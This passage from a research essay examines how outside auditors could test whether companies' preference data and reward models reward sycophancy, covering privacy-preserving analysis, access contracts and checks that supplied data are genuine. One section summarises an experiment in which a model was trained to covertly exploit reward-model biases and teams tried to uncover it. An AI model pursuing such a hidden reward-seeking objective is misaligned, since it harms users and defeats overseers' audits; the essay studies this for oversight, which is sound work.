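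The company can use the raters' labels to check how much of the reward model's bias comes from the data. It would set aside comparisons that the reward model never trained on and compute the agreement margin on invalid claims twice, once from the raters' choices and once from the reward model's predicted probabilities. If the raters' margin is +4% and the predicted margin is +9%, the reward model has added 5 percentage points. In a more demanding check, the reward-model version of the transfer test, the company would train a second reward model on HH-RLHF, with the same underlying model and the same recipe. Both would then score the auditor's pairs, and any difference between them larger than the variation between repeated training runs would have to come from the data.

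The other large gap is that a company may combine several reward signals. Suppose a reward model trained on user ratings gives endorsement of a false belief an advantage of 0.5, while an accuracy grader gives it a disadvantage of 0.3. If one company weights the two equally, endorsement has a net advantage of 0.1. If a second company gives the accuracy grader 80% of the weight, endorsement has a net disadvantage of 0.14. With the starting rate of 30% and the τ of 0.1 used earlier, training would raise the endorsement rate to 54% in the first company and lower it to 10% in the second, although an audit of the user-rating model would give the same result in both. Shapira and colleagues cite a real case, a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a regression to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

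To close this gap, the auditor needs every signal's score for the same responses, the signals' weights, and any rescaling or caps the company applies before adding the scores. The weights may differ between medical questions and casual chat, or change partway through training. A company that wants to keep its weights secret could instead give the auditor the total reward for each response, computed exactly as in training. The auditor could then repeat best-of-N but couldn't tell which signal caused a bad result. To forecast how far training will go, the auditor also needs the KL penalty and the starting model's own responses. The auditor could check that forecast against versions of the assistant saved during training.

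Companies that train directly on pairs have no separate reward model to audit, but the formula for the idealised solution gives them an implied one. If training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/τ), then, apart from a constant for each prompt,

r = τ × log(probability after training / probability before training)

The auditor can run the same test pairs if the company supplies those two probabilities for each response, along with τ. The versions of the assistant must come from immediately before and after preference training, or the implied scores will include the effects of other training stages. As with an ordinary reward model, the auditor can't confirm from the scores alone that the company supplied the versions it used.

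## Analysing user ratings and internal comparisons while protecting privacy

An auditor can test a reward model with invented prompts, but measuring the agreement margin requires the comparisons themselves, and comparisons from product users contain private conversations. Very little has to leave the company, though. It can run a model on its own servers to grade the comparisons on invalid claims and count how often the preferred response agreed with the user more, equally or less. An auditor can calculate the margin and the share of ties from those three counts. The company can compute the confidence interval in the same run, since resampling users requires the individual records.

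Privacy gets harder to protect as a study does more. Researchers want to break results down by subject and stakes, but results for a small group can expose the people in it. They may want to know what kinds of agreement users reward, which requires text as well as numbers. Someone also has to check the grader's work, usually by reading conversations.

### Having a model read the conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented system for studying private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

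1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out identifying details.
2. The system converts the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups similar ones. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
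4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

On 19,476 synthetic transcripts, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Grading pairs of responses is more work, but even at ten times the price per item, screening the 186,000 raw comparisons estimated earlier would cost under $1,000.

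Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy because Tamkin and colleagues found formal privacy methods difficult to apply to free text. They relied instead on several layers of protection and on tests. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an outsider who planted conversations in a local copy of Clio could sometimes learn a synthetic patient's disease from the summaries.

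Anthropic doubts that this could happen in practice. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from results prepared for outside researchers, and failed. Anthropic also argues that attackers would not know when it was sampling conversations or what a study was meant to find out. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or an acquaintance, might know, and that the audit did not consider this. Their criticism of the audit is fair, but the danger mainly concerns written summaries, whereas three large counts contain no text in which a diagnosis could appear.

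The summaries are also poor evidence of how common sycophancy is. Anthropic warns that they tend to be uncharitable, so a summary may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Clio's prompts favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly, and a model required to find a fault in every conversation will report one even when there is none. The published accuracy figures are for topics, and the original paper did not validate judgments of the assistant's behaviour. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed answers to estimate how common something is, and using the summaries to illustrate the results. Minimum group sizes also remove rare combinations, such as false claims about the dose of a particular drug, where agreement could do the most harm.

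### Running outsiders' analyses inside the company

In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers direct such analyses. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations, and the team received only aggregate results. The pilot did not include ratings or comparisons of responses.

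The teams could not read the conversations, so they had trouble spotting badly worded questions. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

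Outsiders could supply the whole analysis for a sycophancy study, including the grader's prompt and the script that computes the margins. They would debug it on HH-RLHF, and the company would run it unchanged on its own data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Google's Gemini as the grader, but a rival company is unlikely to send its users' conversations to Google. It would probably use its own model, so the outsiders would have to regrade HH-RLHF with that model to keep the two margins comparable. A company's model may also grade the kind of agreement it produces too leniently, which makes human checks more important.

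Published statistics can reveal information about individual users too. If a company reports that users showed low frustration in 70% of 100 conversations and medium frustration in 29%, anyone can work out that the user in the remaining conversation showed high frustration. If it publishes counts of which responses users preferred, then publishes them again after one user deletes their data, the difference may reveal which response that user preferred.

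Outsiders must also trust the company to run the agreed code on the agreed data. They can partly check the code by having the company run it on a few hundred comparisons whose results they already know. But the company could still leave out a month of data that makes it look bad.

A secure enclave reduces the need for trust. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read them. The hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, and outsiders can compare this with the code they approved. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's protection, which researchers have bypassed in several earlier designs. The grader also has to run inside the enclave, which limits the choice of hardware and makes errors harder to trace.

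An enclave can't verify that the company loaded all of its data. The company could help by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each preference dataset when it first trains on the data, so that the enclave could later confirm it received the same file. Enclaves also don't limit what the published results reveal. Because the company already holds the conversations, an enclave does more to assure outsiders that the result is genuine than to protect users.

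### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results, whatever else they know. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(all data) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(data without one user) in S)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. With ε at 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Removing any one user's data can therefore make a given result at most 1.65 times as likely or as unlikely.

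The procedure achieves this by adding random noise, and the amount depends on how far one user can move the result. Take 3,350 comparisons on invalid claims, each counting as +1, 0 or −1. If every user supplied one comparison, removing a user changes the total by at most 1. The standard method then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε:

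noise in the total = √2 × 1/0.5 = 2.8 (standard deviation)
noise in the margin = 2.8 / 3,350 = 0.08 percentage points

Sampling error is about 1.3 points, using the variance found in HH-RLHF, so the added noise hardly matters. But if a user may supply up to 50 comparisons, the noise is 50 times as large, or 4.2 points, which would ruin a test with a tolerance of 5 points. These figures assume that the number of comparisons is public and that the noise hides only whether a user took part. Hiding the replacement of one user's choices with another's would require twice as much noise, because a choice can change from +1 to −1.

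A few heavy users can be responsible for most of the noise. Suppose 3,000 users supply one comparison each and seven supply 50 each. Keeping one random comparison from each of the seven leaves 3,007 comparisons and reduces the noise from 4.2 points to 0.09. But if the data come from 67 people with 50 comparisons each, lowering the limit on comparisons per person doesn't help, because it shrinks the dataset as fast as it shrinks the noise. Data from contracted specialists are likely to look like this second case. But specialists' prompts are usually less private than those of product users, so a company may be able to protect them adequately by removing names and restricting access.

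Every further result uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that a company allows for one user's data. Suppose the study also reports the margin for each of the 35 slices described earlier, with about 96 comparisons in each. If each user supplied only one comparison, it falls into one slice, so every slice can use the full ε of 0.5. If a user may supply one comparison to every slice, the slices must share the budget, and each gets an ε of about 0.014.

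| Result | Privacy noise, in points | Sampling error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall margin, one comparison per user | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| Overall margin, up to 50 comparisons per user | 4.2 | 1.3 or more |
| One of 35 slices, one comparison per user | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| One of 35 slices, one comparison per user in every slice | 103 | 7.9 |

A margin can only lie between −100% and +100%, so noise of 103 points makes it useless. A slightly weaker privacy guarantee, which allows a tiny chance of failure, makes the noise grow more slowly with the number of slices, but would still leave tens of points of noise in each. A company that wants many slices should therefore limit each user to one comparison, or report only the few slices named in the plan.

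Readers also have to trust the company to draw the noise only once. With 4.2 points of noise, about one draw in 15 would turn a margin of +6% into zero or less, so a company that disliked its result could redraw until it got a better one. An outside party or an enclave should draw the noise instead.

Differential privacy can also protect written summaries. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative to Clio that uses differentially private methods to group conversations and pick keywords for the summaries, so its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model's ability to remove names. Google has since applied it to real conversations to study what people ask its image generator for (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). These summaries describe what many users have in common, so they would probably miss a rare but dangerous form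 of agreement.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?*, whose reward-model experiment came up earlier, is the published study that comes closest to testing a company's own user ratings. Sharma and colleagues first used Clio and AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for risks to the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, which they group under disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Severe risk was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks to beliefs arose mostly from sycophantic validation and seldom from invented facts.

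They then applied the same classifiers to over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions where any of the three risks was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be due only to higher ratings for conversations about relationships than for those about code.

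Users also gave above-average ratings when the transcript showed that they had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had followed the assistant's advice and acted against their own values. But the researchers often recognised those cases because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

These results are a good reason to suspect that user ratings reward sycophancy, but they don't measure an agreement margin. The ratings cover whole conversations, so a user may have given a thumbs-up to fifty exchanges, most of them flattery, because they liked one useful paragraph. Users also didn't rate alternative responses, so someone who gave a thumbs-up to a response that confirmed their suspicions about a colleague might have liked a careful challenge even more.

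Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and this alone could produce the whole result. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, whether or not the assistant misled them. In ordinary conversations, 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 57% of ratings are positive. When the assistant confirms a cherished belief, satisfied users are more excited, so 4% of them leave a rating. In those conversations 73% of ratings are positive, even though the same share of users is satisfied.

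The categories don't match sycophancy well. On the scale for beliefs, a response that is merely sycophantic or misses a minor factual error counts as mild. The analysis of ratings compared only moderate and severe cases with the average, so ordinary flattery doesn't count towards the result. The risk to actions includes writing a user's romantic messages for them, which need not involve agreeing with anything false. The classifier was within one level of the human rating, on a four-level scale, over 95% of the time. But that figure counts confusing mild with moderate as a success, and the comparison depends on telling them apart.

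Anthropic could get closer to a test with the data it already has. It could label whether users' claims were valid, then find people who had rated both a response that agreed with an invalid claim they made and a response that corrected one. Comparing each person's two ratings would control for how generously they rate, but not for differences between the two conversations or how they chose which responses to rate.

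### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 of this kind. It used a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess whether the assistant was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the 38,000, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

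The figure for spirituality is hard to interpret because the study did not publish validity labels. If somebody asks how to pray for a sick parent, a grader may see an assistant that works within their faith as uncritical, even though it has done nothing wrong. Relationship conversations have a similar problem, since the assistant hears only one side. Anthropic's examples are more clearly faults, such as agreeing from one person's account that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

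Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against the assistant (18%) as when they didn't (9%). This is a reason to include conversations with several exchanges in any test of preference data, since a study of first responses alone would miss how users rate the assistant when it gives in to pushback.

The study describes how the assistant behaved but not how users rated it. Anthropic could apply the same classifier to rated conversations and publish how often users gave a thumbs-up to sycophantic and to frank responses in each subject. Self-selection would still bias the results, but they would concern sycophancy directly.

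The study also suggests how to check a grader without reading conversations that users expected to stay private. Users who press a feedback button on Claude.ai share the conversation with Anthropic, and staff checked a small number of the classifier's judgments on such conversations. This approach suits a study of user ratings, which covers the same conversations that staff can read. Those conversations may not be representative of side-by-side tests, since people who volunteer feedback can differ from those who pick a response because the product asked them to. To check the grader on side-by-side tests, the company would need separate permission from a random sample of the users who took part.

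Anthropic used the findings to train newer models on invented relationship scenarios. For each scenario, the model wrote two responses, and another instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. A company may therefore be able to partly offset its users' taste for sycophancy with comparisons that no human has judged.

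### Searching comparisons without a hypothesis

All of these analyses look for something that researchers defined in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find out what raters reward without such a list. It works as follows:

1. The system converts each response into an embedding and subtracts one embedding from the other, which gives a numerical description of how the two responses differ.
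2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a limited set of recurring features. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the rater's choice when the responses are equally long.

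The first three steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, without using the raters' choices. Raters can't reveal a preference for a trait if the two responses they compare never differ in it. The last step shows which preferences the raters expressed.

This distinction matters because a company's small agreement margin may only mean that its response pairs rarely differ in agreement. The company could check this before paying for any judgments and, if so, generate pairs that differ more.

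Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets and found that raters' tastes often conflicted. In Chatbot Arena, where the refused requests were often toxic, refusing lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised it by 12 points, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no agreement margin in that dataset. Its annotators may dislike agreement with false claims but still enjoy encouragement, which is often harmless.

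The features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60% of cases, at least one active feature matched the annotator's own explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore finds much of what drives raters' choices, but it could easily miss a weak preference for agreement.

Two choices in the study make it less suitable for finding sycophancy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, which include some of the clearest cases of a user being wrong. They also computed embeddings from the responses without the prompts, so "The wall is easily visible from orbit" has the same embedding whether it agrees with a user's mistake or contradicts a user who was right. Adding the prompts did not improve predictions in their tests, but overall predictive performance is a poor guide to whether the method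 would detect agreement with the few users who were wrong.

A company could adapt the method by grading its comparisons and then running the regression only on pairs with invalid claims. The autoencoder could still learn its features from all the pairs, since a subset of 3,350 may be too small. If raters rewarded "gives a direct answer without qualification" in replies to mistaken users, the company would have a specific pattern to investigate and should then test it on new data.

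The third step needs changes before it can run on private data, because a description based on five pairs could reveal what somebody wrote. The company could instead apply the learned features to public response pairs and have the language model describe the pairs in which each feature is strongest, so that the descriptions contain no private text. However, a feature found only in the company's own data might have no good public example. The company would then have to leave it unnamed or describe it using data from a large group of users.

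### Collecting ratings that can support a test

If users choose when to rate responses, no privacy method or statistical adjustment can fully remove the resulting bias. A company can collect better ratings by controlling who rates, what they see and when they rate it.

The simplest change is to ask a random sample of users to rate a response, instead of waiting for volunteers. Some will ignore the request, so the company should record how many. If 60% answer and 70% of those ratings are positive, the positive share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. Offering a random half of the sample a small reward would help narrow this range. If more of that half answer but the share of positive ratings stays the same, the people who don't answer would probably give similar ratings. The company can also ask users for permission to show the conversation to outside researchers, who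 would supply the human labels needed to correct the grader.

Asking a random sample of users for ratings still doesn't show how they would have rated a different response. To estimate this, when a user makes an invalid claim, the system could generate several responses, have the grader find one that agrees and one that corrects the user, and show one of the two at random. The difference between the two groups' shares of positive ratings then estimates the effect of agreement, including the tone and length that usually come with it. If about 70% of ratings are positive, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference takes about 1,320 ratings per group, or 4,400 users per group if 30% respond. The company must request ratings in the same way from both groups, because users who have just been corrected may be more likely to leave a rating without being asked.

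The company could also show both responses side by side, which would measure the agreement margin directly. But a user who sees both learns that the claim is disputed and may think about it more carefully. Showing one response is closer to ordinary use.

Either design would show some users a false statement, although the assistant might have shown it to them anyway. The company should use only responses that its current model produces without special instructions, leave out medical and other high-stakes claims, and correct the error afterwards. An outside ethics board should approve the plan.

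The last change is to ask the same user again later. Someone who liked being told to confront their sister may feel differently after the confrontation. Anthropic has proposed following up with people who asked Claude for guidance, though through interviews rather than ratings. In a ratings study, the company would show users the same response again a week or a month later and repeat the original rating question. A randomly chosen group of users should give their first rating only then, to separate the effect of time from the effect of having answered before.

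Time alone may not change the ratings of people who still believe the false claim. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted a false belief gave more positive ratings than average, and that most of these users showed no regret. When companies ask users to rate a response again later, they could therefore first show half of them a short, sourced note about the claim. If that half's ratings fall and the others' don't, users originally rewarded agreement partly because they didn't know they were wrong.

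## Getting independent researchers access they can rely on

Outside researchers need a company's permission to run an experiment on its users or compute a margin from its private comparisons, so they have to negotiate what they may see and publish. They also need a way to check that the data and reward model they receive are the ones the company used.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Most studies of sycophancy need much less access than that, and a company will find a narrow request harder to refuse.

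### The least access each study needs

| Study | Least access | What it still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling public pairs | None | How raters judge the company's own material |
| Scoring the auditor's own pairs | Reward-model scores, and some held-out comparisons to calibrate them | Whether a bias came from the raters or from training the reward model |
| Best-of-N | Reward-model scores, and responses from the assistant before preference training | The effect of other reward signals |
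| Agreement margin in production data | Counts from a random sample, graded on the company's servers, with a small part that people can read | Why the margin differs from the public one |
| Crossed relabelling | The text of some sampled comparisons, and the annotation guidelines | What the assistant learns from the data |
| Forecasting the effect of training | Every reward signal and its weight, or the total reward, plus the KL penalty | The effect of other training stages |
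| Tracing data through training | A place inside the company | Whatever staff and records conceal |

An auditor can learn a lot from a reward model's scores while the company discloses little. The company can return the scores through a web interface without handing over the model. The test of matched true and false responses needs 6,000 scores for 1,000 questions, and best-of-N sampling with 32 responses to each of 500 prompts needs another 16,000.

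Annotation guidelines contain no user data, and an auditor could read them in a day or two. They show whether the company told its raters to check facts, penalise flattery or avoid ties. The auditor needs every dated version, because the company may have trained one reward model on comparisons collected under several versions. Raters don't always follow instructions, so the auditor also needs a sample of their choices.

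Even a perfect sample of raters' choices can differ from the data that trained the reward model. Suppose three raters judge each pair, each independently picks the more agreeable response 55% of the time, and the company trains only on the majority's choice. The majority picks the agreeable response 57.5% of the time, so its margin over the other response rises from 10 percentage points in the raw choices to 15 in the training data. A written description of the data processing might mention the majority vote, but a researcher inside the company could read the code and find steps that nobody thought to mention.

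### An experiment on levels of access

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a model's flaw without being told what it was. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even where this made its responses worse for users. They first trained it on invented research documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that were only described in the documents.

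Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its responses, did not. With the weights, teams could look inside the model for concepts that were active when it behaved oddly. They could also search the training data for documents that might explain the behaviour.

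This is suggestive, but the experiment was small. If exactly one of four equally capable teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which they needed. The training data included documents that described the biases outright. A company's preference data won't contain an explanation that raters like flattery, so an auditor would have to infer it from thousands of choices.

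An auditor testing for sycophancy also knows what to look for, which the teams did not. The fourth team's failure is therefore a poor reason to dismiss tests based only on reward-model scores. It does suggest that auditors should want training data when they are trying to learn where a bias came from or whether there are others that nobody suspects.

### What the contract should contain

A company can give generous access and still control the result if it chooses the data, sees the test questions early or decides what gets published.

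The auditor should therefore draw the sample. Suppose the agreement margin varies between months with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the company offers the month with the lowest margin out of the last 12. On average, that month's margin would be about 4.9 points below the true mean, which is nearly the whole 5-point tolerance used earlier, even though nobody altered a record. To prevent this, the company can first fix a numbered list of all comparisons it used in training, with their sources and dates but no text. The auditor then selects numbers using a random seed that neither side could have known in advance, such as the result of a future lottery draw. If the company can't produce a selected record, the auditor reports it as missing.

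A company that scores test items on its own servers can read them, so the auditor can withhold the items until the company has published a cryptographic fingerprint of its reward model. If the company then adjusts the model to the test, the fingerprint will no longer match. After scoring, the auditor should treat the items as known to the company and write new ones for the next audit.

The auditor should lodge the preregistered plan before receiving any production data, and should publish any later change with a reason.

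Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with different rights to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can publicly dispute. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. A sycophancy study could manage with the middle tier's access, but researchers shouldn't accept the lowest tier's terms, because if a company can block a report, outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished study is unfinished or went badly.

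Redactions can also leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

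A sycophancy study can avoid much of this problem because its main result fits in a small table. Before the work starts, the researchers and the company can agree on an empty version with spaces for the counts, intervals, missing records and human checks of the grader. The contract should forbid the company from redacting anything in that table. The company could have 30 days to remove personal information from the rest of the report, but not to contest the findings.

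Conversations with staff need their own rule. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. In a study of preference data, the most important thing an engineer could tell the auditor would be that a file isn't the one the company trained on. The contract should therefore require a named officer to attest in writing, before the auditor sees any results, which data and which reward model the company used.

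Unfavorable results have to be published as well. Suppose a company's data do reward sycophancy, but each small study has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company commissions five independent studies, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it. A public register should list each study when the parties sign the contract, with its plan and the date its report is due, so that readers know how many studies were commissioned.

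Who pays for a sycophancy audit also matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A foundation or a pooled industry fund, rather than the company being audited, could pay for the audit.

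### Checking that the materials are genuine

An auditor can follow every term of such a contract and still analyse the wrong file. A company might supply an old reward model by mistake, or a dataset that was cleaned up after training. Several checks can detect this, and each covers a different weakness.

Cryptographic commitments let an auditor detect later changes to the data. The company computes a hash of each comparison, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. It then hashes these strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single string, the root, remains. It publishes the root when it trains the reward model. When the auditor later selects a comparison from a dataset of 10 million, the company supplies the record and 24 other hashes, from which the auditor can recompute the root and compare it with the published one. If the company had altered 1% of its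 records after publishing the root, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered record 95% of the time. The company should add a random string to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short conversation and confirm the guess by hashing it.

A matching root proves that the record was in the file on the date of the commitment, but not that the file was complete or that the company trained on it.

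Attested computation can show that the reward model was trained on the file. If the training hardware signs a record of its work, like the enclaves described earlier, that record can link the dataset's root to a fingerprint of the finished model. Everyone still has to trust the hardware, and the company has to set this up before training starts. The record also doesn't show that the company used that reward model to train its assistant.

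The auditor can test this last link with records that many companies would keep anyway. During reinforcement learning, the training system can log the reward for each response. The auditor picks logged responses at random, scores them again with the supplied reward model and compares the two sets of scores, which should match apart from tiny numerical differences. If the company had used another reward model for 5% of the responses, a sample of 60 would reveal it 95% of the time. Where several signals make up the reward, the log must record each one separately. This check assumes that nobody has rewritten the logs, but it doesn't require trusting special hardware.

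Retraining an existing reward model is the most direct way to check its training data. A second run with the same data, order, settings and starting model should produce nearly the same scores. The company can reduce the computation needed by repeating only parts of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol in which the developer hands over the data and the versions of the model saved during training, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training between those versions. If a repeated stretch matches the original, that is strong evidence that the model learned from those data at that point, but it gives no information about the stretches the verifier didn't repeat.

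If the company kept no intermediate versions, the auditor can train a new reward model on a random sample of, say, 50,000 comparisons and test it and the company's model on the same pairs. Finding a similar bonus for agreement in both models would fit the company's account, though other data could also have produced it. If the bonuses differ, that wouldn't prove deception, because a smaller dataset or a different underlying model can also change the result.

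Another check uses the fact that models usually fit their training data slightly better than new data. Suppose the reward model predicts the rater's choice in 78% of 2,000 comparisons that the company claims to have trained on, and in 72% of 2,000 similar comparisons that it set aside. The 6-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so the model almost certainly learned from at least some of the first group. The gap may be much smaller if the company trained on each comparison only once, and the test can't detect data that the company never disclosed.

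To find omitted data, an auditor needs records that the company keeps for other reasons. If annotation vendors billed for 400,000 comparisons and the company's list has 310,000, the company has to explain the other 90,000. It may have a good reason, such as removing careless raters, but the auditor should then compute the margin in the discarded comparisons too. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have no invoices, so the auditor would compare the dataset with the product's count of clicks. These records also come from the company, but altering accounts and product statistics to match a dataset would take more people and planning than leaving out a file.

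### Two lessons from Facebook

A comparison like this exposed a serious error in data that Facebook gave to academics. Social Science One, a partnership that began in 2018, gave researchers figures on how people had viewed and shared web links. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. In September 2021, Alba reported in The New York Times's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the figures covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings were clear from their activity. Facebook blamed a technical error.

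A published hash wouldn't have revealed the omission, because researchers had received exactly the file that Facebook had prepared. The omission was also systematic, so analysing more of the data couldn't correct it. The same thing could happen to preference data if, for example, an export script dropped every conversation that a topic classifier couldn't label. Before starting the analysis, an auditor should ask for simple totals from a second system to compare with the export.

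Meta, formerly Facebook, offered stronger terms for its studies of the 2020 US election. The outside academics registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over their papers' conclusions, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. In *Independence by Permission*, Wagner (2023), who observed the project independently, judged the research rigorous but advised against using the arrangement as a model. Meta still heavily influenced the agenda, and the academics depended on its staff to know what they could ask for.

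One of these studies compared users who were given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual algorithm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) reported that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, and that people saw less untrustworthy news while these were in force. The experiment's results may have been correct for the feed people saw in those months, but that was not Facebook's normal feed. Preregistration can't prevent this, because it fixes the analysis and not the product under study. A contract for a sycophancy audit should therefore require a dated list of every change to the rating instructions, the filters and the models that wrote the responses. The list should also cover the months before the study, in case the company tightened its instructions once it knew an audit was coming.

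### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on its September promise, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

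The exception for customer data matters most for sycophancy. It probably covers conversations that users have rated, in which case METR can't read the user ratings even with the highest level of access Anthropic offers. The published exceptions don't include contracted raters' comparisons, annotation guidelines or the weights of the reward signals, so METR could probably examine those. But the team's work concerns risks from misaligned models, and Anthropic has not announced plans for it to study preference data.

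Anthropic's spring 2026 research pilot offers a way around the exception, because it analysed users' conversations without showing them to the outside teams. The samples came from the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans and excluded business and API customers, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic could use the same system to grade rated conversations, and METR could check from inside the company that Anthropic had run the agreed code on the agreed data.

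OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to the announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive "training and evaluation data", source code and saved versions of models, but only as each evaluation requires. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

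None of these assignments involves testing preference data for sycophancy. Transluce may find sycophancy if OpenAI's alignment tests cover it, but those tests measure the model's behavior. METR's access includes transcripts from the training run, which could show what the rewards encouraged, though a run that rewards correct code or proofs would reveal little about raters' preferences.

The pilot is also much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). HeadTopics' copy of the full report adds that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships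 over time.

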